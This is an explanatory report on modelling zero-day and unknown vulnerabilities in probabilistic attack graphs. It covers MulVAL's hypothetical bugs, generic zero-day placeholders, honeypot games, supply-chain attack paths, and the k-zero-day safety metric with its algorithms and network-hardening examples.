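# Representing Zero-Day and Unknown Vulnerabilities in Probabilistic Attack Graphs

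## What is a probabilistic attack graph, and why does it miss unknown flaws?

A probabilistic attack graph is a model of a computer network that estimates how likely an intruder is to reach a protected asset, such as a database, by exploiting software flaws one after another. The underlying attack graph is a directed graph that links conditions (a network connection, a running service, a privilege the attacker holds) to the exploits they allow, and each exploit to the new conditions it produces. The probabilistic version gives every exploit a number and combines these numbers into a probability of compromise for each machine. Administrators use the results mainly to decide what to patch first, since they rarely have enough staff to patch everything or permission to interrupt critical systems.

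The idea of an attack graph comes from fault trees, which safety engineers draw to show how component failures combine into an accident. In *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer (2013) trace the first graphical model of attacks to 1991. By 2023, there were at least 70 named variants, according to Wachter's *Graph Models for Cybersecurity* (2023). The most relevant variant here is the Bayesian attack graph, which is an attack graph turned into a Bayesian network, so that each node has a probability that depends on its parents.

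These graphs normally list only published flaws, so they leave out zero-day vulnerabilities. A zero-day is a flaw with no public patch, because the vendor does not know of it or has not yet fixed it.

### A two-step attack

Singhal and Ou (2011) work through the example of a small company network in *Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The network's web server is reachable from the internet. Its database server sits behind a second firewall and accepts connections only from the web server. The web server runs Apache and the database server runs MySQL, and each program has a published flaw.

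To attack the web server, the intruder needs all three of these conditions, which makes this an AND link: traffic from the internet can reach the web port, Apache is listening there, and the installed version has the flaw. The exploit then produces a new condition, the ability to run code on the web server. From there the inner firewall lets the intruder reach the database port, and if MySQL is running and has its flaw, a second exploit gives full control of the database server. An OR link means that any one of several exploits is enough to produce the same condition.

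*Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues, 2015) defines an attack graph as G = (E ∪ C, R_r ∪ R_i), where E is the set of exploits and C is the set of conditions. The "require" edges R_r run from conditions to exploits, and the "imply" edges R_i run from exploits to conditions. The paper assumes that an attacker never gives up a privilege once gained. This keeps the graph manageable. Older designs drew one node for every possible state of the whole network, which produced far too many nodes.

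Next come the probabilities. Singhal and Ou attach to each exploit the chance that it succeeds when all its preconditions hold, 0.2 for the Apache flaw and 0.6 for the MySQL flaw. In a Bayesian network these numbers go into conditional probability tables. The one for the database server looks like this:

| Does the attacker control the web server? | Database server compromised | Database server not compromised |
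| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| No | 0 | 1 |

The attacker controls the web server with probability 0.2, so the probability that the attacker compromises the database server is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.12.

Nodes with more than one parent need a rule for filling in the table. For AND links, Muñoz-González and colleagues multiply the exploit probabilities and enter zero if any parent condition is missing. For OR links, they use noisy-OR, 1 − ∏(1 − p), where the product runs over the exploits whose parent conditions the attacker has reached. In their example, an attacker can take over a machine through its secure shell service (probability 0.1) or its remote shell service (0.9). With both routes open, the entry is 1 − (1 − 0.1)(1 − 0.9) = 0.91.

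The reason to use a Bayesian network instead of multiplying along each path by hand is that paths can share steps. Singhal and Ou add employee workstations that can also reach the database and have a flaw in their web browser. An employee visits a malicious site with probability 0.8, or picks up the attack from the company's own web server, if it is compromised, with probability 0.5. The browser exploit works with probability 0.9. The attacker gets no foothold only if the Apache exploit fails (0.8) and the attack through the malicious site also fails (1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28), which has probability 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.224. In the remaining 0.776 of cases the attacker can reach the database port, and 0.776 × 0.6 gives 0.47, the figure in their results. Treating the web server and the workstations as independent would give a slightly wrong answer, because controlling one helps the attacker compromise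 the other.

The exact calculation is computationally demanding for large graphs. Muñoz-González and colleagues point out that a brute-force table for just 40 nodes would fill 8,192 gigabytes, and much of the technical literature is about avoiding that table.

All of these are prior probabilities, meaning they apply before there is any evidence about a particular attack. The same network can also update these probabilities when there is new evidence. In a second worked example, from *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues, 2016), a database server starts with a 79.9% probability of compromise. An alarm on the mail server raises this to 84.8%. Patching the flaw that leads from the mail server to the database lowers it to 24.2%.

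The exploit probabilities usually come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of published vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. The conversion is rough. Singhal and Ou map the "access complexity" rating to 0.2, 0.6 or 0.9, while Muñoz-González and colleagues divide the exploitability subscore by ten. The Apache flaw above has high access complexity and an exploitability subscore of 4.9, so it gets 0.2 by one method and 0.49 by the other. Muñoz-González and colleagues concede that CVSS does not measure the probability of exploitation, but argue that administrators use the output to rank threats, so the absolute values matter less. That argument seems fair for published flaws but works much less well for flaws that are missing from the graph.

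### Why the graph returns zero

In the workstation example, patching MySQL lowers the database server's probability of compromise from 0.47 to exactly 0. The calculation is correct because the MySQL flaw was a precondition of the only exploit against that machine in the graph. Singhal and Ou say only that the patch eliminates the "known risk". MySQL is still running, and the web server and every workstation can still connect to it, so an intruder with an unpublished MySQL exploit could follow the same route as before.

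The score of 0 also does not reflect differences in exposure. A server offering twenty services to the whole internet and a server offering one service to a single trusted machine both score 0 if none of their services has a published flaw.

*k-Zero Day Safety* (Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, 2013) shows how this can mislead an administrator. Its toy network has two machines behind a firewall and no known flaws, so it appears secure in both a vulnerability scan and an attack graph. The administrator can leave the secure shell service on one machine open to everyone or restrict it to a few addresses. Because the network already appears secure, the open setting looks preferable, as it is simpler and more convenient. Falling back on ranking does not help here, because the ranking itself is wrong.

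Researchers know about this gap, and some explicitly exclude zero-days from their models. Muñoz-González and colleagues do so in their 2015 and 2016 papers, where they also exclude insider threats and social engineering (tricking people into helping the attacker). They explain that although adding a node or attack path for a zero-day is easy, choosing a reasonable probability of success is hard. The only method they found in the literature was to ask the network administrator for a subjective estimate, which they call a challenging task. Later work adds zero-days to the graph as placeholder exploits. Singhal and Ou also list zero-days among the open challenges.

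### Four events behind one word

Part of the difficulty is that "the probability of a zero-day" could mean several things. For an unpublished flaw to let a particular attacker into a particular machine, four events have to happen:

1. The flaw exists in the software that the machine runs.
2. This attacker possesses a working exploit for it.
3. The attacker chooses to use the exploit here.
4. The exploit works on this target.

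The probability of a successful attack through that flaw is the product of four terms, each conditional on the ones before it:

P(exists) × P(possesses | exists) × P(uses | possesses) × P(works | uses)

For published flaws, the standard models need to estimate only the last term. A scanner reports that the flaw exists. In their 2016 example, Muñoz-González and colleagues assume a generic attacker who is willing to attack, and the model gives every attacker the same probability of success. These simplifications are tolerable when anyone can find a description of the flaw, and often a ready-made exploit, but not for zero-days, where the terms behave quite differently from one another.

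Existence is probably the least informative term for an analyst. Large programs nearly always contain some undiscovered flaw, so this term may be close to 1 for most products in a network, though the flaw still has to be one that helps an attacker from their current position in the network.

The probability that an attacker possesses a working exploit depends on the attacker as much as on the software. It can be close to 0 for a petty criminal and equal to 1 for an intelligence agency that already has the exploit. An attacker who has a working MySQL exploit has it for every server running a vulnerable version. In the 2015 model of Muñoz-González and colleagues, by contrast, success on one host does not change the probability of exploiting the same flaw on another.

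An attacker who has a zero-day exploit may save it for a better target or get in with a published flaw instead. The exploit has a limited life, which ends when someone discloses the flaw and the vendor fixes it, and each use risks making that happen sooner. Even if the attacker uses the exploit, it can fail, for instance because the target has an unusual configuration.

An example with invented numbers shows why it is useful to keep these probabilities separate. Suppose a flaw certainly exists, and an attacker has a 5% chance of having an exploit for it, a 50% chance of using the exploit if they have it, and an 80% chance of succeeding if they use it. The probability of a successful attack through this flaw is then 0.02. If the attacker definitely has the exploit and nothing else changes, the probability is 0.4, twenty times higher. The 0.02 figure is an average over two cases and matches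 neither, since the probability is 0 without the exploit and 0.4 with it.

### The view that unknown flaws cannot be measured

When this work began, security researchers generally believed that unknown vulnerabilities could not be measured, according to Wang and colleagues. They cite McHugh (2006), a two-page workshop paper in *Quality of protection* with the subtitle "measuring the unmeasurable?". In a 2010 conference version of their work, Wang, Jajodia and colleagues gave the usual reasons for this belief: software flaws are less predictable than hardware faults, and the process of finding flaws and developing exploits seems chaotic.

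Bellovin (2006), in *On the Brittleness of Software and the Infeasibility of Security Metrics*, asks why software has no equivalent of the fire-resistance rating that builders can look up for a wall. He reasons that all software has bugs, and that in security software some of those bugs will be security-critical. Even a well-audited program may contain a hole that an attacker can exploit very quickly, and nobody has a metric for the effort it takes to find that hole. Layers of defence do not solve this problem, because once an attacker is through one layer, it no longer hinders the attack on the next. The total effort is therefore at most the sum of the efforts for each layer, and each of those is small. Attackers can also buy a copy of the system and practise on it.

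Bellovin's argument fits poorly with attack graphs, where every extra step multiplies the probability of success by a number below 1. The two don't strictly contradict each other, since his argument is about effort and the graphs calculate probability. But if he is right about how easily a capable attacker can break each layer, then the numbers being multiplied are all close to 1 for that attacker, and a long path offers little more protection than a short one. The 0.12 in the two-step example depends on the Apache exploit failing four times out of five, which is a strange assumption about an attacker who has rehearsed it on an identical server.

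When Bellovin presented this argument at a 2006 workshop on security metrics, an attendee named Lindstrom replied that it showed metrics to be necessary, not impossible, according to a summary published by USENIX, a computing association. That reply gives a reason to want a metric but doesn't answer Bellovin's objection that nobody knows how to build one. Jansen (2009) takes a more moderate position in *Directions in Security Metrics Research*, a review for NIST. He argues that no metric can express a system's security in an absolute sense, because understanding of its weaknesses deepens over time and an old assessment tends to look too favourable in hindsight. This doesn't rule out relative comparisons, such as whether one network layout is safer than another.

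Wang and colleagues object that the sceptical view would allow a security metric only after people have fixed every potential flaw, when nobody would need one. They accept, as a worst case, that the likelihood of an unknown flaw cannot be measured, and instead count how many such flaws an attacker would need. Other researchers assign the unknown flaws a probability and run the Bayesian network as before. Both approaches first require a node in the graph for a flaw that nobody has found.

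## How can a graph include a flaw that nobody has found?

An attack graph describes each exploit by what the attacker must have beforehand and what the attacker gains, not by the technical details of the flaw. An analyst who is willing to guess those two things can therefore add a placeholder exploit, which is a node for a flaw that nobody has found. In the company network that Singhal and Ou describe, the administrator removed a route to the database by patching the published flaw. A placeholder exploit against MySQL would restore that route.

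### Hypothetical bugs in MulVAL

*MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) describes an early way to include undiscovered flaws. The paper presents a program that works out which data an intruder could reach on a network. Its designers wanted administrators to be able to ask whether their network would still be secure if two new security advisories came out tomorrow.

MulVAL uses Datalog, a logic language that consists of facts and rules. The facts describe the network, for example that the web server program listens on port 80, that the firewall lets internet traffic through to that port, and that a scanner has found a certain flaw. One rule combines these facts, as the AND link for the Apache exploit does, to conclude that an attacker can run code on the machine. The rule works for any flaw that fits the pattern, whether or not the flaw is real.

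Real flaws enter the program as `vulExists` facts. For an imaginary one, the analyst writes a `bugHyp` fact instead:

`bugHyp(webServer, httpd, remoteExploit, privEscalation).`

This posits a flaw in the web server program that gives a remote attacker the program's privileges. A one-line rule then turns it into an ordinary vulnerability:

`vulExists(Host, VulID, Prog) :- bugHyp(Host, Prog, Range, Consequence).`

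The condition is to the right of the `:-` sign and the conclusion is to the left. Another rule specifies the bug's range (local or remote) and its consequence. MulVAL then treats the hypothetical bug like a published one, and no other rules need to change.

To test a network against two unknown flaws, MulVAL adds a bug to both programs in every possible pair and checks whether an intruder can reach data that the administrator's policy forbids. The query doesn't specify a host, range or consequence, so each bug exists on every machine that runs the program and can take whatever form helps the attacker. If no pair leads to a violation, the network can withstand two hypothetical bugs.

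On an artificial network with 1,000 hosts and 20 kinds of program, a desktop PC of the time took 12 seconds to check each bug on its own and 273 seconds to check every pair. Twenty programs form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 15,504 sets of five, so at the same speed per set, checking would take about 27 minutes for the triples and six hours for the sets of five. Ou and colleagues considered the slowdown acceptable because administrators can run this analysis in advance.

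Hypothetical bugs can also change the importance of known ones. When Ou and colleagues ran MulVAL on part of a real network with seven hundred users, the workstations had four published flaws. An attacker could exploit one remotely, through the image library libpng, and the administrators patched it. The other three were in the operating system's kernel and useful only to someone who could already run code on the machine. Since all the users were trusted, MulVAL found no remaining violation, and the administrators could avoid rebooting the machines to patch the kernel. But this assumes that outsiders have no other way in. With a hypothetical bug in another client program, an outsider could run code as an ordinary user and then take full control through one of the kernel flaws.

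MulVAL's hypothetical test is pass-or-fail, so it does not distinguish a program whose flaw would expose one forbidden file from a program whose flaw would expose everything. *Modeling modern network attacks and countermeasures using attack graphs* (Ingols, Chu and colleagues, 2009) added zero-day exploits to NetSPA, an attack-graph system from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. According to Wang and colleagues, the method ranks applications by how serious the consequences would be if each had a single zero-day. An administrator can use the ranking to decide which programs to isolate or replace first. The ranking does not account for how likely each program is to have a flaw, and because the method considers one zero-day at a time, it misses damage that requires two.

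### The generic zero-day exploit

Wang and colleagues wanted to compare whole network designs, so they needed a placeholder for unknown flaws that fits any service. They reason that nobody can assume anything specific about an unknown flaw, such as how hard it is to exploit, but they can use generic properties of known flaws.

For a service s, they write the placeholder as (v_s, h, h′), meaning an attack from host h on host h′ through an unknown flaw in s. It has three preconditions:

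1. (s, h′): the service runs on the destination host and is accessible over the network.
2. (h, h′): the source host can connect to the destination host.
3. (p, h): the attacker already has a privilege on the source host.

The effect is (p_s, h′), which means the attacker gains the service's privilege on the destination host. In the MySQL example, s is MySQL, h is the web server and h′ is the database server. An attacker who can run code on the web server would gain the privileges of the MySQL account on the database server.

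That account may not have full control of the machine, so Wang and colleagues define a placeholder for privilege escalation, (v_p, h, h), which starts and ends on the same host. Its preconditions include the privileges of the network services on that host, and its effect is a further privilege p, such as root (full control).

An analyst can generate all of these placeholders from a list of hosts, services, privileges and connections. The graph also keeps the published exploits, so an attack can combine both kinds. An attacker can use a published flaw in place of a zero-day.

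In an ordinary attack graph, a firewall's rules determine which connections exist, and the firewall itself can never fail. But a firewall runs software, which can have flaws. Wang and colleagues therefore count any network device that could have a zero-day as a host, and they keep blocked connections in the model because an exploit might reopen them.

Their toy network shows why both choices matter. The firewall blocks outside requests to host 2, which holds the asset, but lets them through to host 1. If the secure shell service on host 1 is open to everyone, the attacker has three routes to the asset. The attacker can exploit the web service on host 1 and then the secure shell on host 2, or exploit the secure shell on both hosts. The third route is to exploit the firewall, which reopens the blocked connection, and then attack the secure shell on host 2 directly. If the analyst had treated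 the firewall as a fixed set of rules, or deleted the blocked connection, the graph would not include this third route.

The same applies to software that restricts access to a single machine. When the administrator limits the secure shell on host 1 to a few addresses, the filter that enforces the limit gets its own placeholder, whose effect is to lift the restriction.

Even this small network has eight placeholders. A network of 100 hosts with five services each, where every host could connect to every other, would have 100 × 99 × 5 = 49,500 for the services alone. Many of these represent the same flaw in the same product, so k-zero-day safety counts related placeholders once, while some Bayesian models link them to a shared parent node.

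### Flaws that only the attacker can see

A defender who uses placeholders knows where the unknown flaws might be and can plan around them. In some game-theoretic models, the defender lacks this knowledge, and the attacker's graph is larger than the defender's.

*Cyber Deception against Zero-day Attacks* (Sayed, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) models a defender who places honeypots, fake targets that catch intruders, along the edges of an attack graph. Each node is a host, and each edge is an exploitable route from one host to another. A zero-day is one extra edge that only the attacker knows about. The researchers find the best honeypot plan for the graph both sides can see, then add a hidden edge and calculate how much better the attacker can do against the same plan.

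When Sayed and colleagues tested new edges on a 20-node network, the most damaging one raised the attacker's expected reward from 153 to about 400. The tenth most damaging still doubled it, to 307, while some edges made no difference. The worst edges opened several new routes or led close to a target. These rewards are points that combine each host's value with various costs, so they can't be read as probabilities. The true worst case is probably higher, because they left out edges straight from an entry point to a target, whose effect they thought was obvious.

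*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), a doctoral thesis, hides nodes instead of edges. It uses a game called Cut-the-Rope, in which an intruder already inside the system moves unnoticed towards a target while the defender inspects one location at a time. In the formal version in *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), the intruder has to start again if the defender inspects a node on the intruder's path in time.

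Mayoral-Vilches played the game on attack graphs of two industrial robots, an arm with 11 nodes and a mobile robot with 16. When the defender could inspect every intermediate node at regular intervals, the game's optimal strategy lowered the intruder's chance of success, compared with random inspection, from 30.6% to 12.8% on the arm and from 29.8% to 7.7% on the mobile robot.

The thesis then restricts the defender to a random subset of the nodes, for example 75%, while the intruder can still use every node. Mayoral-Vilches treats each node outside the subset as a zero-day. Both strategies did worse by about the same amount, so the optimal one kept its advantage. He gives no figures for the loss and leaves a systematic study for later.

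This is fairly weak evidence about real zero-days. The missing nodes were chosen at random from graphs that security experts had already drawn, so they represent steps that someone knew about. Which node is missing probably matters a lot. On the arm, the optimal strategy with regular inspections put nearly all of the defender's effort into three nodes, so leaving out one of those should hurt the defender far more than leaving out a node that would never be inspected.

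*The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (2024) models a zero-day as a move in the game rather than as part of the graph. An ordinary attack on an accessible machine succeeds with a probability that depends on the machine, while a zero-day attack always succeeds. Both carry a penalty for the attacker. Because the attacker always has an exploit, the decision to use it is the only one of the four events in a zero-day attack that remains uncertain.

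These games all require guessing, because whoever sets one up has to decide what the hidden edge connects, which nodes are missing, or what the special move can do. One advantage of the hidden edge over the standard placeholder is that it can connect two hosts even if the model lists no service between them.

### Routes that the placeholder leaves out

The placeholder of Wang and colleagues is pessimistic about software, since every network service might have a usable flaw. It is much more optimistic about routes, because the attacker can move between hosts only through services that accept network connections or that control access to them. This was deliberate. They borrow from software security the idea of modelling a system's interfaces and not its internal details, and point out that a full list of local programs isn't always feasible, as intruders can install their own. As a result,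 the standard placeholder misses or blurs several kinds of attack:

- Client software, such as browsers and document viewers, opens files and connects outwards but does not offer a service, so the first precondition fails. The infected website in Singhal and Ou's example is an attack of this kind. Ingols and colleagues found that client-side attacks were a serious threat on a working network of 84 hosts, and MulVAL already had a rule for them in 2005.
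- Flaws in local software appear only as privilege escalation, with one placeholder for each privilege and none for individual programs. The model therefore can't show the benefit of removing a risky program from a machine.
- Some hardware flaws let one program read another program's memory. The attacker gains data, while the placeholder's only effect is a privilege. MulVAL has a similar gap for software flaws that leak or alter data, because the vulnerability database it used did not specify which data. This is a serious gap if the asset is information that an attacker wants to copy.
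- Stolen credentials let an intruder log in without exploiting any flaw, and one password may open many machines that run different software.
- Physical media, such as USB drives, can carry malicious code to a machine with no network connection. The second precondition never holds for that machine, so it looks unreachable.
- In a supply-chain attack, malicious code arrives inside software from a legitimate supplier, through a connection that the administrator allows.

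An analyst can add some of these by hand as initial conditions, facts that are true before the attack begins. Wang and colleagues treat insider attacks and user mistakes this way. The drawback is that initial conditions require no effort from the attacker. If an analyst marks a workstation as already compromised, but the intruder would have needed a browser zero-day to compromise it, the count omits that zero-day.

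Supply-chain attacks are the hardest of these to reduce to a single starting fact, because one compromise can pass through several organisations. In the 3CX attack of 2023, the attackers put a backdoor into X_Trader, a program from Trading Technologies. An employee of 3CX, which makes business phone software, installed X_Trader on a personal computer. The attackers then used the employee's remote connection to enter 3CX's systems and insert malicious code into its desktop application. 3CX distributed the application to its customers with a valid signature. An attack graph of a customer's network would not have shown any of these steps.

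*Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (Soeiro, Robert and Zacchiroli, 2025) extends MulVAL to cover supply-chain attacks. It adds facts that record which components and tools went into each program, where it was built, and which machines run it. New rules pass a compromise along these links. A malicious program compromises the machine it runs on, a compromised build machine makes the programs it produces malicious, and a signing key stored on a compromised machine casts doubt on everything that relies on the key. The new rules also connect to MulVAL's existing ones in both directions, so an ordinary network attack on a build machine can start a supply-chain attack.

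The extension can also represent flaws that turn an ordinary program into a network service. Soeiro and colleagues give the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used Java logging library. The generic zero-day exploit can't represent such flaws because it requires the service to exist already.

An organisation needs a lot of data about the supply chain of its software, which may be difficult to get for proprietary products. The analysis took 53 seconds for 3,000 hosts and 39,000 pieces of software, but almost five hours for 15,000 hosts and 195,000 pieces of software. It works out the consequences of flaws and compromises that the analyst has declared. To study a supplier compromise that nobody has discovered, the analyst would have to add an imaginary malicious component to the starting facts, much as `bugHyp` adds an imaginary bug.

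## How does k-zero-day safety work?

k-zero-day safety measures the smallest number of distinct zero-day vulnerabilities, k, that an attacker would need to compromise a given asset. MulVAL's test with two hypothetical bugs gives only a yes or no answer. A network that withstands every pair of these bugs has a k of at least 3. Wang and colleagues presented the metric in 2010, and a longer journal version followed in 2014. They were partly inspired by k-anonymity, a measure of data privacy that is also a single integer and doesn't depend on the application.

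K-zero-day safety counts unknown flaws instead of estimating their likelihood, partly because the scores for published flaws measure how hard a flaw is to exploit, not how hard it is to find.

The number of zero-days an attack requires can still indicate risk, because the attacker must have them all at the same time and each one must work in this particular network. Zero-days don't last long, so Wang and colleagues consider it much less likely that one attacker has many at once. If an attacker had an independent 5% chance of holding each flaw, the chance of holding two particular flaws would be 0.25%, and three would be 0.0125%. They mention this exponential decline but don't rely on it, because they regard the discovery of flaws as chaotic. They claim only that a network with a larger k is relatively more secure.

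### The definition

The count depends on the same-flaw relation, written ≡ᵥ, which specifies when two placeholder exploits count as one. This happens in two cases:

- Both exploits use the same vulnerability. An example is an attack on the secure shell service (ssh) on two hosts that run the same program.
- One exploit attacks a service, the other raises the attacker's privilege on the same host, and the service exploit already gives the attacker that privilege. If ssh runs with full control of the machine, the attacker needs no further flaw. If a sandbox or virtual machine isolates the service, the escalation counts separately.

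An attack sequence is a list of exploits in which every precondition either holds at the start or results from an earlier exploit. For a set F of zero-day exploits, the number of distinct flaws is

d(F) = the size of the largest subset of F in which no two exploits are related by ≡ᵥ.

For an asset a, let seq(a) be all the attack sequences that reach it, and let E₀ be the set of zero-day exploits. Then

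k(a) = min { d(q ∩ E₀) : q ∈ seq(a) }.

For each sequence of exploits that reaches the asset, the analyst ignores the published exploits and counts the distinct flaws used by the rest. The lowest count across all sequences is k. An asset that an attacker can reach through published flaws alone therefore has k = 0.

Wang and colleagues write the count as a distance between two sets of exploits, one of which is always empty when they calculate k. They can then prove that this distance is a metric in the mathematical sense, meaning that it is zero only for identical sets, is the same in both directions, and satisfies the triangle inequality. The proof does not show whether k tracks security in practice.

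If k is 2, an attacker with only one zero-day fails, whichever one it is, but an attacker with the right two may succeed. This covers only the routes that the model includes. The terminology is easy to misread. Formally, an asset is k′-zero-day safe for every k′ below k, so an asset with k = 2 is 1-zero-day safe, but Wang and colleagues also allow the looser phrase "2-zero-day safe" for it. Their 2010 paper describes a network with k = 1 as able to resist at most one zero-day attack, even though a single zero-day is enough to break it.

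An asset can also be a logical combination of conditions. To destroy a file that is backed up on a second machine, an attacker must compromise both machines (AND). To read the file, the attacker needs to compromise only one of them (OR). NOT can express a condition the attacker must avoid, such as setting off an alarm.

For a whole network, Wang and colleagues average k over all the assets, weighted by their value. This average can hide a poorly protected asset. For example, two equally valuable assets with k = 1 and k = 5 have an average of 3, even though one zero-day may be enough to compromise the first.

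### The two ssh policies

In the toy network from the previous section, the attacker wants full control of host 2, and both inside hosts run the same ssh program. A conventional attack graph can't distinguish between leaving ssh on host 1 open to everyone and restricting it with an address filter, but the counts differ:

| Route to host 2 | Distinct zero-days, ssh open | Distinct zero-days, ssh restricted |
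| --- | --- | --- |
| Web service on host 1, then ssh on host 2 | 2 (web, ssh) | 2 (web, ssh) |
| ssh on host 1, then ssh on host 2 | 1 (ssh) | 2 (filter, ssh) |
| Firewall, then ssh on host 2 | 2 (firewall, ssh) | 2 (firewall, ssh) |
| k (the lowest count) | 1 | 2 |

Under the open policy, an attacker with one ssh exploit uses it twice. Under the restricted policy, the attacker must find a second flaw, in the filter, the web service or the firewall.

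Read strictly, the formal definition gives the open policy k = 2 too, so the difference between the policies disappears. A complete attack sequence ends with an escalation to full control of host 2. The relation that Wang and colleagues specify for this network relates the ssh exploit on host 2 to both the ssh exploit on host 1 and the escalation on host 2. But it does not relate the ssh exploit on host 1 to the escalation, so those two count as distinct flaws. The easiest repair is to leave out the escalation whenever the service exploit already gives full control, as the paper's informal diagrams do.

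The relation also depends on the judgement of the analyst, who has to decide which services, operating systems and applications could share a flaw. Products from different vendors may contain the same library, as many did in the case of Log4Shell. An analyst who misses this will count one flaw as two and overstate k.

### Why finding k is hard

Finding k is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the graph.

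The toy network shows one reason the calculation is difficult. An ordinary shortest-path algorithm, such as those that plan car journeys, needs to store only the shortest distance to each intermediate point. Under the open policy, the attacker can reach host 1 with one zero-day in either the web service or ssh, but only an attacker who used ssh can take the next step without a new zero-day. The algorithm therefore has to track which flaws the attacker has used so far, and the number of combinations can grow exponentially.

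Finding k is NP-hard even when no two exploits share a flaw, because of AND links. Wang and colleagues prove this by starting from a problem already known to be NP-hard, finding the attack sequence with the fewest exploits in an ordinary attack graph. They put a separate zero-day in front of each published exploit, for example in a personal firewall that blocks access to the flawed service. The attacker needs that zero-day to use the exploit and gains nothing else from it. Each sequence then has as many zero-days as published exploits, so any fast method for finding k would also solve the older problem quickly.

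NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and Wang and colleagues offer three algorithms for different situations. The most general one works backwards from the asset. It replaces each condition with the exploits that produce it, joined by OR, and adds to each exploit its own preconditions, joined by AND. Conditions that hold at the start drop out. For the restricted policy, leaving out the final escalation, the result is

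(web on 1 AND ssh on 2) OR (filter on 1 AND ssh on 2) OR (firewall AND ssh on 2).

Each bracket is a minimal set of exploits that compromises the asset, and k is the lowest count among the brackets. This method is always exact, but the formula can become enormous. If an attack has 20 steps in a row and the attacker can take each one in two ways, the formula has 2²⁰ brackets, more than a million.

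Often an administrator only needs to know whether k reaches some target, say 3. For this, Wang and colleagues use a forward search that checks whether an attacker could reach the asset with at most two distinct zero-days. The search first applies every published exploit it can, since those don't count toward k. It then tries each available zero-day in turn and repeats both steps, ending a branch when it reaches the asset or would need a third distinct zero-day. If any branch reaches the asset, k is below the target.

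The running time is proportional to |C| · |E₁|² · |E₀|ˡ, where C is the set of conditions, E₁ the published exploits, E₀ the zero-day exploits, and l the length of the longest attack sequence the search must consider. Wang and colleagues describe this as polynomial when k is fixed. That description seems too generous because l can be large even when k is small. An attacker with one ssh flaw may use it on fifty machines in a row, which adds one to the zero-day count but fifty to the length of the sequence. Searching over flaws instead of individual exploits would avoid this. MulVAL already treats a flaw as a single unit when it adds a bug to every machine that runs a program. With n possible flaws and k = 3, such a search would have to check about n²/2 pairs.

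The remaining algorithm treats the problem as a shortest-path problem, which is fast but requires two assumptions. The first is that each attack on a new host needs only one condition on another host, as when the attacker uses machines as stepping stones. The second is that exploits that share a flaw are on the same host or on neighbouring ones. For each point on a path, the algorithm stores a count of the flaws it has finished with and a list of exploits that may share a flaw with a later step. If the lists stay short, the running time grows roughly as |H|⁴ · |E₀|, where H is the set of hosts.

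The assumption about neighbouring hosts looks doubtful for real organisations, which tend to run the same operating system and ssh program almost everywhere. Their lists would grow long, and the speed advantage would shrink.

### Larger networks

All three algorithms need the complete attack graph, which may be too large to generate. *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues, 2013) describes a way to build only the parts needed for the calculation.

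An administrator first chooses a minimum acceptable value for k. A forward search like the one above checks whether the network meets this minimum, dropping any partial attack that already uses too many zero-days. If the network fails, the administrator should harden it before continuing. If it passes, a faster search looks for an attack that uses few zero-days, keeping only the best few partial attacks at each node. The number of zero-days in the attack it finds is an upper bound on k, because k is the smallest number needed by any attack that works. If this bound is low enough, a final search calculates k exactly, reusing the part of the graph already built and ignoring attacks that need more zero-days than the bound.

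In experiments by Albanese and colleagues, confirming that k was above 3 took about 20 seconds on a graph with 80,000 nodes, and the search usually generated less than half of the graph. The search for an upper bound could process almost 90,000 nodes in under 20 seconds, but it slowed considerably when it kept more partial attacks.

The upper bound is quick to compute but not always close to the true k. When the search kept one partial attack per node, the bound was about 1.4 times the true k. It was closer when the search kept more partial attacks, and it tended to be closer on larger graphs. Albanese and colleagues had to find the true k by brute force, so they checked accuracy only on graphs with 7 to 341 nodes. The graphs in the speed tests were more than 200 times larger than the largest of these.

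The error is also dangerous, because a k that is too high makes the network look safer than it is. In the toy network with the open policy, the search may try the firewall first and return 2 when the true value is 1, which would make the open policy look as good as the restricted one. An administrator who wants a guarantee should use the check against a minimum.

### How changes to a network affect k

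Because k is a number, network hardening can be treated as an optimisation problem. An administrator can look for the changes that raise k the most within a budget, or for the cheapest way to reach a given k. Usual measures such as firewalls, isolation, patching and removing unneeded services can all raise k by making the attacker use more flaws. Wang and colleagues stress that none of these measures always raises k, and their case studies, which use small invented networks, are mostly about measures that fail to raise it.

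Software diversity is the best example. If the two hosts in the toy network with the open policy ran different ssh programs, the attacker would need a flaw in each, and k would rise from 1 to 2. Wang and colleagues measure this with effective diversity, (k − k_min)/(k_max − k_min), where k_min is the value of k if all the services share one flaw and k_max is its value if no two services share a flaw. For the open policy it is (1 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 0, so all of the possible gain from diversity is still available.

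In another example network, three web servers run the same software, so one flaw can compromise all three. Any of them can connect to a protected ssh server. Here k is 2, and it would still be 2 if the web servers ran different software, because the attacker needs only one of them to reach the ssh server.

Diversity probably makes this network less secure. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of holding an exploit for any given web server program, independently of the others. With one program on all three servers, the chance of getting into at least one server is 5%. With three different programs, it is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The metric doesn't show this change because k is the length of the shortest attack and does not depend on how many attacks have that length.

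An administrator can use the same reasoning to decide what to patch. In one network, an attacker needs four distinct zero-days to reach a protected host: one in a web service, one in ssh, and one in each of two firewalls. The administrator has left rsh, a remote access service, running on a management machine. This opens a new route that requires a flaw in rsh instead of a flaw in one of the firewalls, so k is still 4. But if rsh has a published flaw, k falls to 3. A published flaw in a file transfer service elsewhere in the network does not change k, so patching it is less urgent for protecting this host. A conventional attack graph would show both published flaws as irrelevant, because a firewall prevents the attacker from reaching the host.

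Moving a machine can also backfire. An administrator finds a published flaw in a machine's personal firewall and, as a temporary fix, moves the machine behind a main firewall, where new rules are supposed to enforce the same restrictions. From its new position the machine can connect to a web server that it couldn't reach before. The attacker can now reuse two flaws along the way, and k falls from 3 to 2. (Wang and colleagues give the original value as two, but both of the attack sequences they list for it need three.)

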